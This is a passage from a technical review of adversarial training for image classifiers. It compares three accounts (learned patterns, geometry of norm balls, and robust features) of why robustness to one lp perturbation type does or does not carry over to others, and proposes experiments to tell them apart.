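Demontis and colleagues measured evenness by dividing the sum of the absolute weights by the number of weights times the largest absolute weight. This gives 1 for the evenly weighted classifier in the 100-value example and 0.01 for the one-weight classifier. Evenness did not always predict security. On the PDF data, a machine that mixed the two penalties had less even weights than a standard one but resisted the attack better. Their explanation is that the attacker could only increase keyword counts, while the measure allows for changes in both directions.

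Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) partly extend the argument to neural networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, which analyses networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In these networks, the input gradient replaces the weights of a linear classifier. It measures how strongly the output responds to each input value, and it can differ from image to image.

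Lunk and colleagues rewrite adversarial training as ordinary training plus a penalty on how much the output can change within the perturbation budget. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow while the budget shrinks to zero at a matching rate. In this limit, training yields a classifier that, among those with the lowest ordinary loss, minimises the average dual norm of the input gradient plus a term for the network's complexity. For ℓ∞ training the dual norm is ℓ1, which favours gradients concentrated on a few input values.

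In the linear case, the penalty becomes ‖w‖₁ plus a multiple of ‖w‖₂. The two classifiers from the example have equal ℓ2 norms, but the evenly weighted classifier has an ℓ1 norm of 10 and the one-weight classifier has an ℓ1 norm of 1. The penalty is therefore again lower for the one-weight classifier, which is fragile to sparse changes. In experiments, Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training made the gradients sparser and lowered their average ℓ1 norm.

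This is good evidence that exact ℓ∞ training can produce sparse sensitivity in a nonlinear model. But the proof concerns the limit as the perturbation budget approaches zero, and its reformulation is exactly equivalent to adversarial training only for certain losses and classes of model. A sparse gradient also isn't enough to make a network fragile under ℓ1, because the ℓ1 attack exploits the gradient's largest entry, and training may shrink that entry along with all the others.

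### When no classifier can resist both

In the 100-value example, a compromise between the norms was available. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed data for which none exists. Their model has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀ (at least one half) and −y otherwise.
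- x₁ to x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

The feature x₀ is strong. Each of the other features is almost useless alone, but together these weak features predict the label well. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each has a mean of ±0.02. Their sum has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

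A classifier can rely on x₀ or on the sum, but neither withstands both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η, here 0.04, cannot change the sign of x₀, but it can shift the sum by 400, which moves its average from 200 to −200. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can change x₀ from +1 to −1, but it can shift the sum by only 2.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, at these budgets, every classifier has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They call such pairs of perturbation types mutually exclusive.

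The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first has label +1, and the ℓ∞ attack shifts all its weak features by −2η. Its strong feature, x₀, still follows the distribution for label +1, but its weak features now follow the distribution for label −1. The second input has label −1, and the ℓ1 attack reverses its x₀. The two attacked inputs then have the same distribution but different correct labels, so any answer the classifier gives is correct for exactly one of them. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 100%. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy against the ℓ∞ shift has 10% against the ℓ1 reversal.

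The theorem applies to any classifier, even one built with full knowledge of the data distribution, so more data or a better inner search would not help. It gives the clearest case of a failure across norms that does not depend on the examples used in training.

But its assumptions are strong. The features are independent once the label is known, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related. The information about the label is split between one strong feature and many weak ones, and each budget is just large enough to reverse either the strong feature or the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data, but suggest that current models may be vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics with some of the same properties.

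The result is also sensitive to the budgets. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh reduce the ℓ∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η and raise the ℓ1 budget from 2 to 3, with α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier then reaches at least 65% accuracy even when the attacker can choose either attack for each input. It adds three times the sign of x₀ to a weighted sum of the other features. Taking the sign limits the damage from a large change to x₀, a protection that no linear classifier has.

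Tramèr and Boneh prove that a similar conflict exists between ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations or shifts of the image, using a slightly noisier strong feature. When a shift can move that feature to any of 49 positions, a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error below 10%, but any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error across the two. *TaFD* (2026) makes a related argument about colour changes. A classifier that ignores colour must get the same margin from the remaining directions, which requires a larger gradient overall and so makes the classifier easier to attack under an ℓp norm.

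Later papers sometimes treat the theorem as a general law. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) calls mutually exclusive perturbations a "fundamental limitation" and measures conflicts among attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. Its results don't fit mutual exclusion very well, because training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most of the semantic attacks tested. Training on most semantic attacks did reduce ℓp robustness, but if the two types were mutually exclusive, robustness to either would rule out robustness to the other.

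### Robustness between two norms

Geometry can also help the defender. Croce and Hein showed in 2019 that a linear classifier robust to both an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball is also robust to their convex hull, which adds every point on a line segment joining a point in one ball to a point in the other. Because the classifier is linear, a mixture of 30% of an ℓ1 perturbation and 70% of an ℓ∞ perturbation reduces the margin by 30% of the first one's effect plus 70% of the second's. If neither perturbation causes an error by itself, the mixture doesn't either.

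The hull is much roomier than the two balls. For budgets ε₁ and ε∞, with neither ball inside the other, the smallest ℓp norm of any perturbation outside the hull is

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − a + a^q)^(1/q)

where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and q is again the dual exponent of p. For budgets of 12 and 8/255 the ratio is 382.5, so a is 0.5. With p = q = 2, the expression in brackets is 382.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 382.25, and the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.61. (A later paper by the same authors prints 0.6178 for these budgets, slightly more than the formula gives.) A linear classifier that resists the usual ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks therefore also resists every ℓ2 attack at the usual budget of 0.5.

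For an arbitrary classifier, robustness to both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.22, hardly more than ℓ1 robustness alone guarantees. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation outside both balls changes one input value by 8/255 and every other value by about 1/255. A linear classifier that is robust to both balls will still classify the perturbed input correctly, but a nonlinear one might not.

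The proof also gives the shortest perturbation that leaves the hull. It changes about 382 values by about 8/255 each, which uses up the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets at the same time. Its sparsity index is about 19.6, well above that of a typical ℓ1 step and well below the maximum of 55.4. In the 100-value example, the budget ratio is 20, and the formula gives a radius of 2/√20, or 0.45. The 20-weight compromise needs a margin of the same size. For weights of Euclidean length 1, the margin is the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, and any such classifier that survives both attacks needs a margin of at least 0.45.

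A ReLU network divides the input space into many pieces and applies a different linear function in each, and the guarantee holds only within a single piece. Croce and Hein therefore measure how far an image is from the edges of its piece and from the decision boundaries, under both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For each norm, they then apply the formula to the smaller of the two distances.

In ordinary networks the pieces are too small for this to be useful, so they added a training penalty that pushes the edges away from the training images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was provably robust to all three perturbation types (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) on at least 35.4% of test images, compared with at most 2% for the other training methods tested. But the budgets were 2, 0.1 and 2/255, far below the usual ones, the network was small, and its clean accuracy was only about 53%.

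The hull result is a conjecture for networks at the usual budgets. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, expected it to hold approximately and used it to justify training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations without any ℓ2 ones. To test it, they took a network trained under ℓ∞ and briefly fine-tuned it with several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, from 6 and 16/255 to 24 and 4/255. The pairs all give about the same ℓ2 radius for the hull, while the radius guaranteed by the two balls alone varies from roughly 0.13 to 0.44. The curves of ℓ2 robustness were similar for all the pairs, though they could have varied widely if only the balls mattered. Croce and Hein attribute the small drops they saw to lower clean accuracy.

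The test supports the hull account for that network. However, it relied on an attack, which can miss perturbations, and all the models came from the same ℓ∞-trained starting point. The result is also compatible with learned patterns, if a network trained on sparse and dense perturbations can interpolate to those in between.

Tramèr and Boneh tested mixtures more directly. They ran an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ attack on each CIFAR-10 training image and trained a network on whichever did more damage. Its accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker had to choose one of the two attacks and 58.0% when the attacker could blend them. The small difference suggests that the network was close to linear around most images.

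Their appendix shows that the linear argument can fail badly for nonlinear classifiers. In the example where one nonlinear classifier reaches at least 65% accuracy against either attack alone, a mixture of two thirds of the ℓ∞ attack and one third of the ℓ1 attack moves x₀ to 0 and removes the average shift from all the weak features. The input then carries no information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

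### From linear models to deep networks

The linear argument extends approximately to deep networks. In the standard version, given in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the gradient of the loss with respect to the input replaces the weights, and an attack with budget ε raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's dual norm. This is accurate when the gradient hardly changes across the perturbation. But an ℓ1 attack may change a pixel value from 0 to 1, and over that distance ReLU units can switch on or off and change the gradient completely.

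Pixel limits also weaken the linear example. Its ℓ1 attack changes one value by 2, which is impossible if values must stay between 0 and 1. Under that limit, the attack can reduce the one-weight classifier's margin by at most 1.0, so the classifier still fails, but with a margin of −0.2 instead of −1.2. Croce and Hein's calculations for CIFAR-10 show that pixel limits spread out the ℓ1 attack, making it less concentrated than the dual-norm formula assumes.

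A network can also become robust in ways that no linear classifier can. Tramèr and Boneh examined the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.3. All but three of the filters in its first layer had very small weights. Those three worked as thresholds, with no output until a pixel value exceeded about 0.3 or, for one of them, 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so a change of at most 0.3 cannot switch these filters on or off. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can make larger changes to a few pixels and cross the thresholds.

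This network's failure under other norms fits the geometric view better than the pattern view. A threshold responds to how much a pixel changes, regardless of how many others change, so it blocks a change of 0.2 to one pixel just as it blocks the same change to every pixel, even though the one-pixel change is far sparser than a typical ℓ∞ training perturbation. The filter fails when a pixel changes by more than 0.3. However, thresholding depends on the images being nearly black and white, and colour photographs have values throughout the range.

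Even with better approximations, the geometric view would identify where a model has no guarantee, but not how far its accuracy will fall there. An ideal ℓ∞ model has a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 0.031, yet Croce and Hein found that real ℓ∞-trained networks keep a substantial part of their accuracy at the full ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The geometric view also cannot explain why a model fails against perturbations inside its own threat model, since the training objective covers those perturbations.

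## The case for robustness that carries over

In practice, ℓ∞-trained networks resist ℓ2 attacks well beyond the radius that geometry guarantees. A third view, which could explain this extra robustness, is that adversarial training changes which image features a network relies on. If the features the network stops using are fragile under many kinds of perturbation, some robustness should extend beyond the training threat model.

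### PGD from many starting points

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets close to the worst perturbation in its threat model. For five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran it from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the endpoints lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, the perturbations were nearly at right angles, and the loss dipped between any two of them.

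If PGD finds nothing better from 100,000 starting points, another attack that uses only gradients (a first-order attack) probably won't either. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that robustness to PGD implies robustness to all first-order attacks. They accepted that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient searches rarely reach. Their tests were consistent with the conjecture, with CIFAR-10 accuracy at 45.8% under 20 PGD steps and 46.8% under 30 steps with a different loss.

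All these searches took place inside one ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ1 attack also uses only gradients, but it looks for perturbations outside that ball, which the experiment did not test. Mądry and colleagues tested ℓ2 attacks separately and did not assume they were covered. But their abstract describes a broader guarantee that "would protect against any adversary", and later papers repeated the conjecture without its limit. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) suggests that such training can give robustness to "all possible examples generated with first order methods", and *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018) presents PGD as universal among first-order attacks. Read literally, both statements would include an ℓ1 attack on an ℓ∞-trained model. Even within one threat model, gradient masking can make a good PGD score misleading.

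Mądry and colleagues argue that if the scattered peaks in the loss are all about equally high, any one of them is enough to measure robustness. Liang and colleagues draw the opposite lesson because the peaks are in different places. Each training step uses only one peak, so the model may never learn to resist the others.

The experiment gives some evidence against that worry. Training used one starting point per image at a time, yet the adversarially trained networks had low losses at the end of every search, on images outside the training set. But peaks can be far apart and still have the same pattern. If a perturbation moves every value by 8/255, reversing half of the changes gives a perturbation at right angles to the original with the same sparsity index, 55.4. Ignoring pixel limits, a random starting point in the ℓ∞ ball of a CIFAR-10 image already has an index of about 48, and PGD's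 sign steps push the changes towards their maximum size. The searches probably all ended at dense perturbations, so they show that robustness carries over to new dense perturbations but give little evidence about sparse ones.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an account of what adversarial training changes. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

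useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robust: E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the robustness condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, so a network will also rely on non-robust ones, which an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training penalises this reliance.

The definition depends on Δ, the set of permitted perturbations. In Tramèr and Boneh's constructed data, the strong feature x₀ is robust under the ℓ∞ budget (if it predicts the label well enough) but not under the ℓ1 budget, while the sum of the weak features is robust under ℓ1 but not under ℓ∞. The account therefore doesn't by itself predict that robustness carries over between norms.

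To show that non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. When the new classes were random, networks trained on this set still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. The perturbations might have added traces of robust features, which would explain part of that score. In a stricter version, the new label depended on the old one, so the robust features pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

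They also built a training set that contained mainly robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network gave the two nearly the same internal features. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they used an ordinary network to build the set instead, the network trained on it had almost no robustness. This is evidence against a strict version of the pattern view, since the robust network produced by ordinary training was never trained on adversarial perturbations. However, the network used to make its training images was, and those images may carry traces of that training.

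A simple model shows how robustness could carry over. Ilyas and colleagues considered two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. When the inputs are independent, the best ordinary classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. ℓ2 adversarial training leaves the means alone but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

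where λ tends to fall as the budget grows. Suppose one input has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They predict the label equally well, but a shift of only 0.1 cancels the mean of the low-variance input. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10. With λ = 1, ℓ2 training gives weights of about 0.38 and 0.09. The table shows the resulting distance from a class mean to the decision boundary.

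| Training | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial under ℓ2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Training under ℓ2 increased the distance under all three norms because the low-variance input was fragile under each of them. The two-input example is only an illustration, since the formula becomes exact only with many inputs. On real images, how much robustness carries over depends on how many of the features fragile under one norm are also fragile under another.

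Non-robust features may not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that rely on these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one set of weights without adding or removing features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that such bugs can exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should learn good representations from them alone.

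### Which features training learns

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove the feature account for a small network. They model an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain the robust feature of the image's class at high strength α, many contain its non-robust feature at low strength β, and all contain noise. In their simulation, one patch has α = 2 and fifteen have β = 1. The ℓ∞ budget is 1.2, which is enough to erase the non-robust feature from every patch but not enough to erase the robust one.

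The network has two layers, and its activation function grows like a cube near zero. Early in training, each feature's weight therefore grows in proportion to the sum of its cubed strengths over the patches. The sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so ordinary training learns the non-robust feature first. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the gradient nearly vanishes and the robust feature stays mostly unlearned. Li and Li prove that the trained network classifies almost all clean test images correctly, but misclassifies almost all of them when an attacker swaps in another class's non-robust feature.

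Adversarial training begins the same way. As the network relies more on the non-robust feature, the attack becomes strong enough to erase that feature, and the feature's weight stops growing. The attack can reduce the robust feature only from 2 to 0.8, so the robust feature's weight keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, this change came at about epoch 150 of 1,000. The resulting network provably resists every ℓ∞ perturbation within the budget on almost all test images, although training used a one-step attack that produced one perturbation per image. On such data, robustness extends beyond the perturbations seen in training, at least within the threat model.

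The result depends on the norm. Li and Li work with ℓ∞ and write that their results extend easily to other norms with p ≥ 2, which leaves out ℓ1. If a single perturbation budget covers the whole image, erasing the strong feature in the simulated data takes a perturbation of size 2 under either ℓ1 or ℓ2, while erasing all fifteen weak ones takes 15 under ℓ1 and about 3.9 under ℓ2. The strong feature, which is robust under ℓ∞, is then easier to erase than the weak ones together, so the extension to ℓ2 seems to need a separate budget for each patch. ℓ∞ training on this data would make the network more vulnerable to a sparse attack, because it shifts the network's reliance from fifteen patches to one. The same shift appears in the geometric account of linear classifiers.

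Li and Li also tracked deeper networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using test sets built with Ilyas and colleagues' method. Networks mostly learned non-robust features under ordinary training, while under ℓ∞ adversarial training they learned robust features more strongly and non-robust ones less. The proof doesn't cover these networks or training with multi-step PGD.

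The robust features a network uses also change during training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that CIFAR-10 networks first learn features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. The networks later drop many of these features, and robust accuracy on test images falls. Wei, Guo and Wang suggest that a shared feature also raises the score of a wrong class, which the training loss penalizes, even though the feature helps rule out the classes that lack it. How far robustness extends may therefore depend on when training stops, though they did not test this across norms.

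### A bound for unforeseen attacks

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked when robustness to the threat model used in training (the source, S) extends to one the trainer does not know (the target, T). They call the adversary unforeseen when T allows every perturbation in S and others as well. The worst-case loss over T is then at least as high as over S, and they aim to limit the difference.

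Their limit uses the variation of the network's features h, which measures how far apart two permitted versions of the same image can be in feature space:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Suppose that the loss changes by at most ρ per unit change in the network's output, and the output by at most σ per unit change in the features. Then

loss over T − loss over S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

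The worst images in S and in T both lie in T, so their features differ by at most the largest distance that V averages. The two constants convert this distance into a limit on the difference in loss.

A trainer who doesn't know T cannot measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, a rule that limits the variation over T given the variation over S, for every network they consider. No such rule exists if S contains only the clean image, because the variation over S is then always zero and can't limit the variation over T. They prove that a linear rule exists for linear features, under a condition on the weights, when S is an ℓp ball and T adds another ℓp ball to it.

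For deep networks, they have only measurements. They looked for the smallest multiple of the source variation that covered the target variation across 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each source norm. The multiple was 1.00 from ℓ∞ at 8/255 to its union with ℓ2 at 0.5, and 16.12 from ℓ2 to its union with ℓ∞. The bound is also loose. For one ℓ∞-trained network and a target of 16/255, it allowed a loss of 12.85, but the measured loss was 2.44.

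### Penalising the variation

The bound suggests reducing the variation over the source during training. Variation regularisation does this by adding a penalty to the adversarial loss:

λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

PGD searches for the two permitted perturbations whose features are furthest apart, and training pulls those features together. In the main experiments, h is the network's output scores, so training rewards stable scores as well as correct answers. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. Each "plus" column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both the training attack and the added one. The warping attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The last column also includes a recolouring attack.

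| Network and source | λ | Clean | Source | Plus ℓ∞ at 12/255 | Plus ℓ2 at 1 | Plus warping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| WideResNet, ℓ∞ | 0 | 85.9 | 49.9 | 28.7 | 20.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
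| WideResNet, ℓ∞ | 0.7 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 35.1 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 14.7 |

The largest gains were against warping, which resembles the training perturbations least. For networks trained on ℓ∞, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks barely improved, and it fell slightly for ResNet-18. The penalty also lowered these networks' clean accuracy, by 9.9 points for ResNet-18 and 13.2 for the WideResNet. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 lost only 2.6 points of clean accuracy and gained 6.1 under all the attacks together. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the decision boundary smoother, which may stop the network from fitting some images.

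### Does the target have to contain the source?

Although the theorem requires T to contain S, it still covers the hard case of a different norm whose ball doesn't contain the training ball. An ℓ2 ball lies inside its union with the ℓ∞ source, so any upper bound on the worst loss over the union also holds for the ℓ2 ball alone. Similarly, each accuracy in the "plus" columns is a lower bound on accuracy under the added attack by itself.

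The objection has more force against some of the experiments than others. Going from ℓ∞ at 8/255 to ℓ∞ at 12/255 tests larger perturbations of a familiar kind, so success wouldn't show that robustness carries over to a new pattern. Even this is not easy, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that models trained at one budget degrade substantially at others. For a new norm, the difficulty lies in the expansion function, and a multiple of 16.12 guarantees little.

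Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) later removed the requirement in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They take any two attacks and measure how far each can move the model's output scores from their values on the clean image. The difference between the model's losses under the two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these distances, averaged over a sample of images, plus a sampling error. For 10,000 images, 95% confidence and a loss capped at 1, that error is about 0.014. The sum still includes the distance under the unknown attack, which the trainer cannot measure.

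Their penalty applies to the distance between the model's scores on a clean input and the furthest scores found under perturbation. In an ℓ2-trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under warping from 2.08% to 48.23% and under ℓ∞ at 8/255 from 28.41% to 34.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.17% to 89.43%. These accuracies are for each attack alone, not for the attacks combined. The gains are hard to explain if robustness depends only on the patterns seen in training, because the training perturbations stayed within the same ℓ2 ball. The search used to compute the penalty might have found new patterns in that ball, but in a related experiment, a penalty using random noise, which is not chosen to cause errors, also raised accuracy under warping, from 0.79% to 26.22%.

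Robustness to a wide range of attacks remained poor in that experiment. The best penalty for the ℓ2-trained network raised accuracy under all twelve attack types together from 0.10% to 6.23%. Training on one kind of perturbation does not always give even partial robustness to another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training on dense PGD perturbations did not consistently help against sparse edits to program files, and that training on the sparse edits gave no robustness to PGD.

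## What each view predicts

All three views are consistent with how the malware detectors failed. The sparse edits had an unfamiliar pattern, fell outside the dense attack's threat model, and may have exploited different features. To distinguish the views, we need tests where their predictions differ.

### Inside and outside the trained threat model

The word "pattern" covers two claims that need separate tests. Suppose an attacker changes ten values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 each. The perturbation is sparse, with an index of √10, or about 3.2, and it falls within the usual ℓ∞ threat model. If the attacker changes the same ten values by 1 instead, the index stays the same, but the perturbation is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

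A network that withstands the training attack can fail against a sparse perturbation inside the threat model only if the inner maximisation missed an adversarial example, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. In this case, the pattern view is a claim about how well the training attack searches the threat model, and a better search would fix the problem.

The pattern view predicts that, of two equally strong perturbations outside the threat model, the one with a pattern more like those seen in training does less damage. The geometric view also predicts failures outside the threat model, but attributes them to the size of the perturbation and to the weights that training favoured.

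*Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports that three ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks kept only 23% to 25% accuracy under an attack outside their threat model, in which the attacker could recolour any ten pixels freely. These figures don't measure robustness to sparse changes of at most 8/255.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) gives a possible example of failure inside the threat model. Sharma and colleagues attacked the top defences from a 2017 competition with low-frequency perturbations, which vary smoothly across the image. The competition limited perturbations to 16/255 under ℓ∞. The defences based on adversarial training were roughly as vulnerable as undefended models. If their training covered the same budget, the inner search for adversarial examples had missed a whole class of permitted perturbations.

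### The predictions side by side

| Test | Learned patterns | Geometry | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same norm and budget, different sparsity in training | Each network is strongest near its own sparsity, and dense training leaves sparse gaps | With a good search, dense training covers sparse perturbations, but sparse training does not cover dense ones | Every network gains at all sparsities that exploit the same features |
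| Another norm at comparable strength | Accuracy falls as the sparsity index moves away from training | Accuracy falls with distance outside the threat model and with the gradient's dual norm | Some robustness remains well outside the threat model |
| Training on a sparse and a dense extreme, testing in between | A weak spot in the middle | Little or no weak spot if the network is nearly linear | No weak spot if the middle exploits the same features |
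| Training on more kinds, testing on a held-out kind | A gain only if the new kind resembles an old one | A gain only as far as the enlarged threat model reaches | A gain that grows as training removes more fragile features |

Changing the norm is the most common test, but it doesn't distinguish the first two views well because it changes the size of the perturbations as well as their pattern.

Testing between two extremes is more informative, because the convex-hull result gives the index at which a nearly linear network should be weakest, about 19.6. A collapse in robustness there would be stronger evidence against the geometric view than success would be against the pattern view, since a network that has learned two patterns might interpolate between them.

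The feature view makes the loosest predictions. It doesn't specify how much robustness should carry over, so almost any partial transfer is consistent with it. To test it properly, an experimenter would also have to measure which features each network uses.

### What can mislead a comparison

Two attacks with the same budget ε can differ in strength. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked ordinarily trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with PGD, letting it change only a random share s of each image's values. The attack's success depended almost entirely on ε·s under ℓ∞ and on ε·√s under ℓ2.

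Both rules follow from a linear classifier, where an attack reduces the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights it can reach. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and a random tenth of the input values holds, on average, a tenth of that sum. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and a random tenth of the values holds, on average, a tenth of the sum under the root. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on a tenth of the values is therefore only as strong as one of 0.8/255 on all of them. A network that resists it may look robust to sparse perturbations only because the attack was weak. The rule holds only partly under ℓ1, and Godfrey and colleagues did not test it on adversarially trained networks.

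Testing at a single perturbation budget can also rank networks in the wrong order. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ kept 70.3% accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget, while one trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together kept 58.9%. The second network becomes more accurate than the first at larger budgets, and comes out slightly ahead over the whole range of budgets.

Gradient masking can make a network look robust when it isn't. Tramèr and Boneh ran several ℓ2 attacks, all with a budget of 2, on an MNIST network trained under ℓ∞ and on one trained under ℓ2.

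| Accuracy under ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| Worst of all ℓ2 attacks for each image | 11.3% | 71.8% |

An experimenter who used only PGD would conclude that ℓ∞ training gives better ℓ2 robustness than ℓ2 training does. This is because the ℓ∞-trained network has threshold filters that are initially off on black pixels and have zero gradients there, so PGD can't use gradients to find which pixels to push over the threshold. The Boundary Attack finds them by trial and error.

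Even without masking, attacks differ greatly in strength. For one network in *Sparse-PGD*, accuracy with ten changed pixels was 69.9% under one existing attack and 24.5% under another. The ensemble of attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* reduces this problem, but all of them use gradients, so the ensemble could still miss the kind of masking seen on MNIST.

Finally, an attack's sparsity can depend on the network it attacks. The steepest ℓ2 step is proportional to the gradient, so it has the same sparsity index. In the 100-value example, the same ℓ2 attack has an index of 10 against the evenly weighted linear classifier and 1 against the one-weight classifier. Adversarial training changes a network's gradient, so it also changes the pattern of any ℓ2 attack on that network. Results labeled "ℓ2 attack" may therefore mix several patterns, and experimenters should measure the index of every perturbation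 instead of inferring it from the norm. Liang and colleagues similarly warn that an "unseen" attack need not produce novel perturbations.

### Calibrating attacks of different kinds

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues proposed a way to compare attacks whose budgets have different units. They used ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, elastic attacks that shift pixels smoothly, and a JPEG attack that limits changes to the image's compressed form. The five types had 32 budgets in total, and within each type, each budget was double the previous one.

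Two rules set the range of budgets for each type of attack, so that every type runs from nearly harmless to severe. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as one trained on unaltered images. At the largest budget, the attack should either greatly reduce accuracy despite adversarial training or alter the images enough to confuse people.

This matches the ranges but not the individual budgets, because the third step of one attack may be stronger than the third step of another. Kang and colleagues therefore accept only conclusions that would hold however the scales were stretched. For example, training against large elastic perturbations raised accuracy against large elastic attacks and lowered it against every other type. Relabelling the budgets would not change the direction of either effect. A claim that one type of robustness carries over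 twice as well as another, however, would depend on the scales.

They deliberately cut the ranges unevenly to show the effect of poor ranges, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they had in the full results. The method guards well against false claims about transfer, but it cannot measure how much of a loss comes from an unfamiliar pattern, because attack types differ in much more than sparsity.

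### A cleaner experiment

A better test of the pattern view would vary the sparsity of the perturbations and hold everything else fixed as far as possible. At every update, the experimenter draws a random set of values for each training image and lets PGD change only those. The share of values PGD can change differs between networks, with one trained on all 3,072 values, another on 30% of them, and so on. The experimenter then attacks each network at every share and records the robust accuracy and median robustness radius in a matrix with one row per training share and one column per test share.

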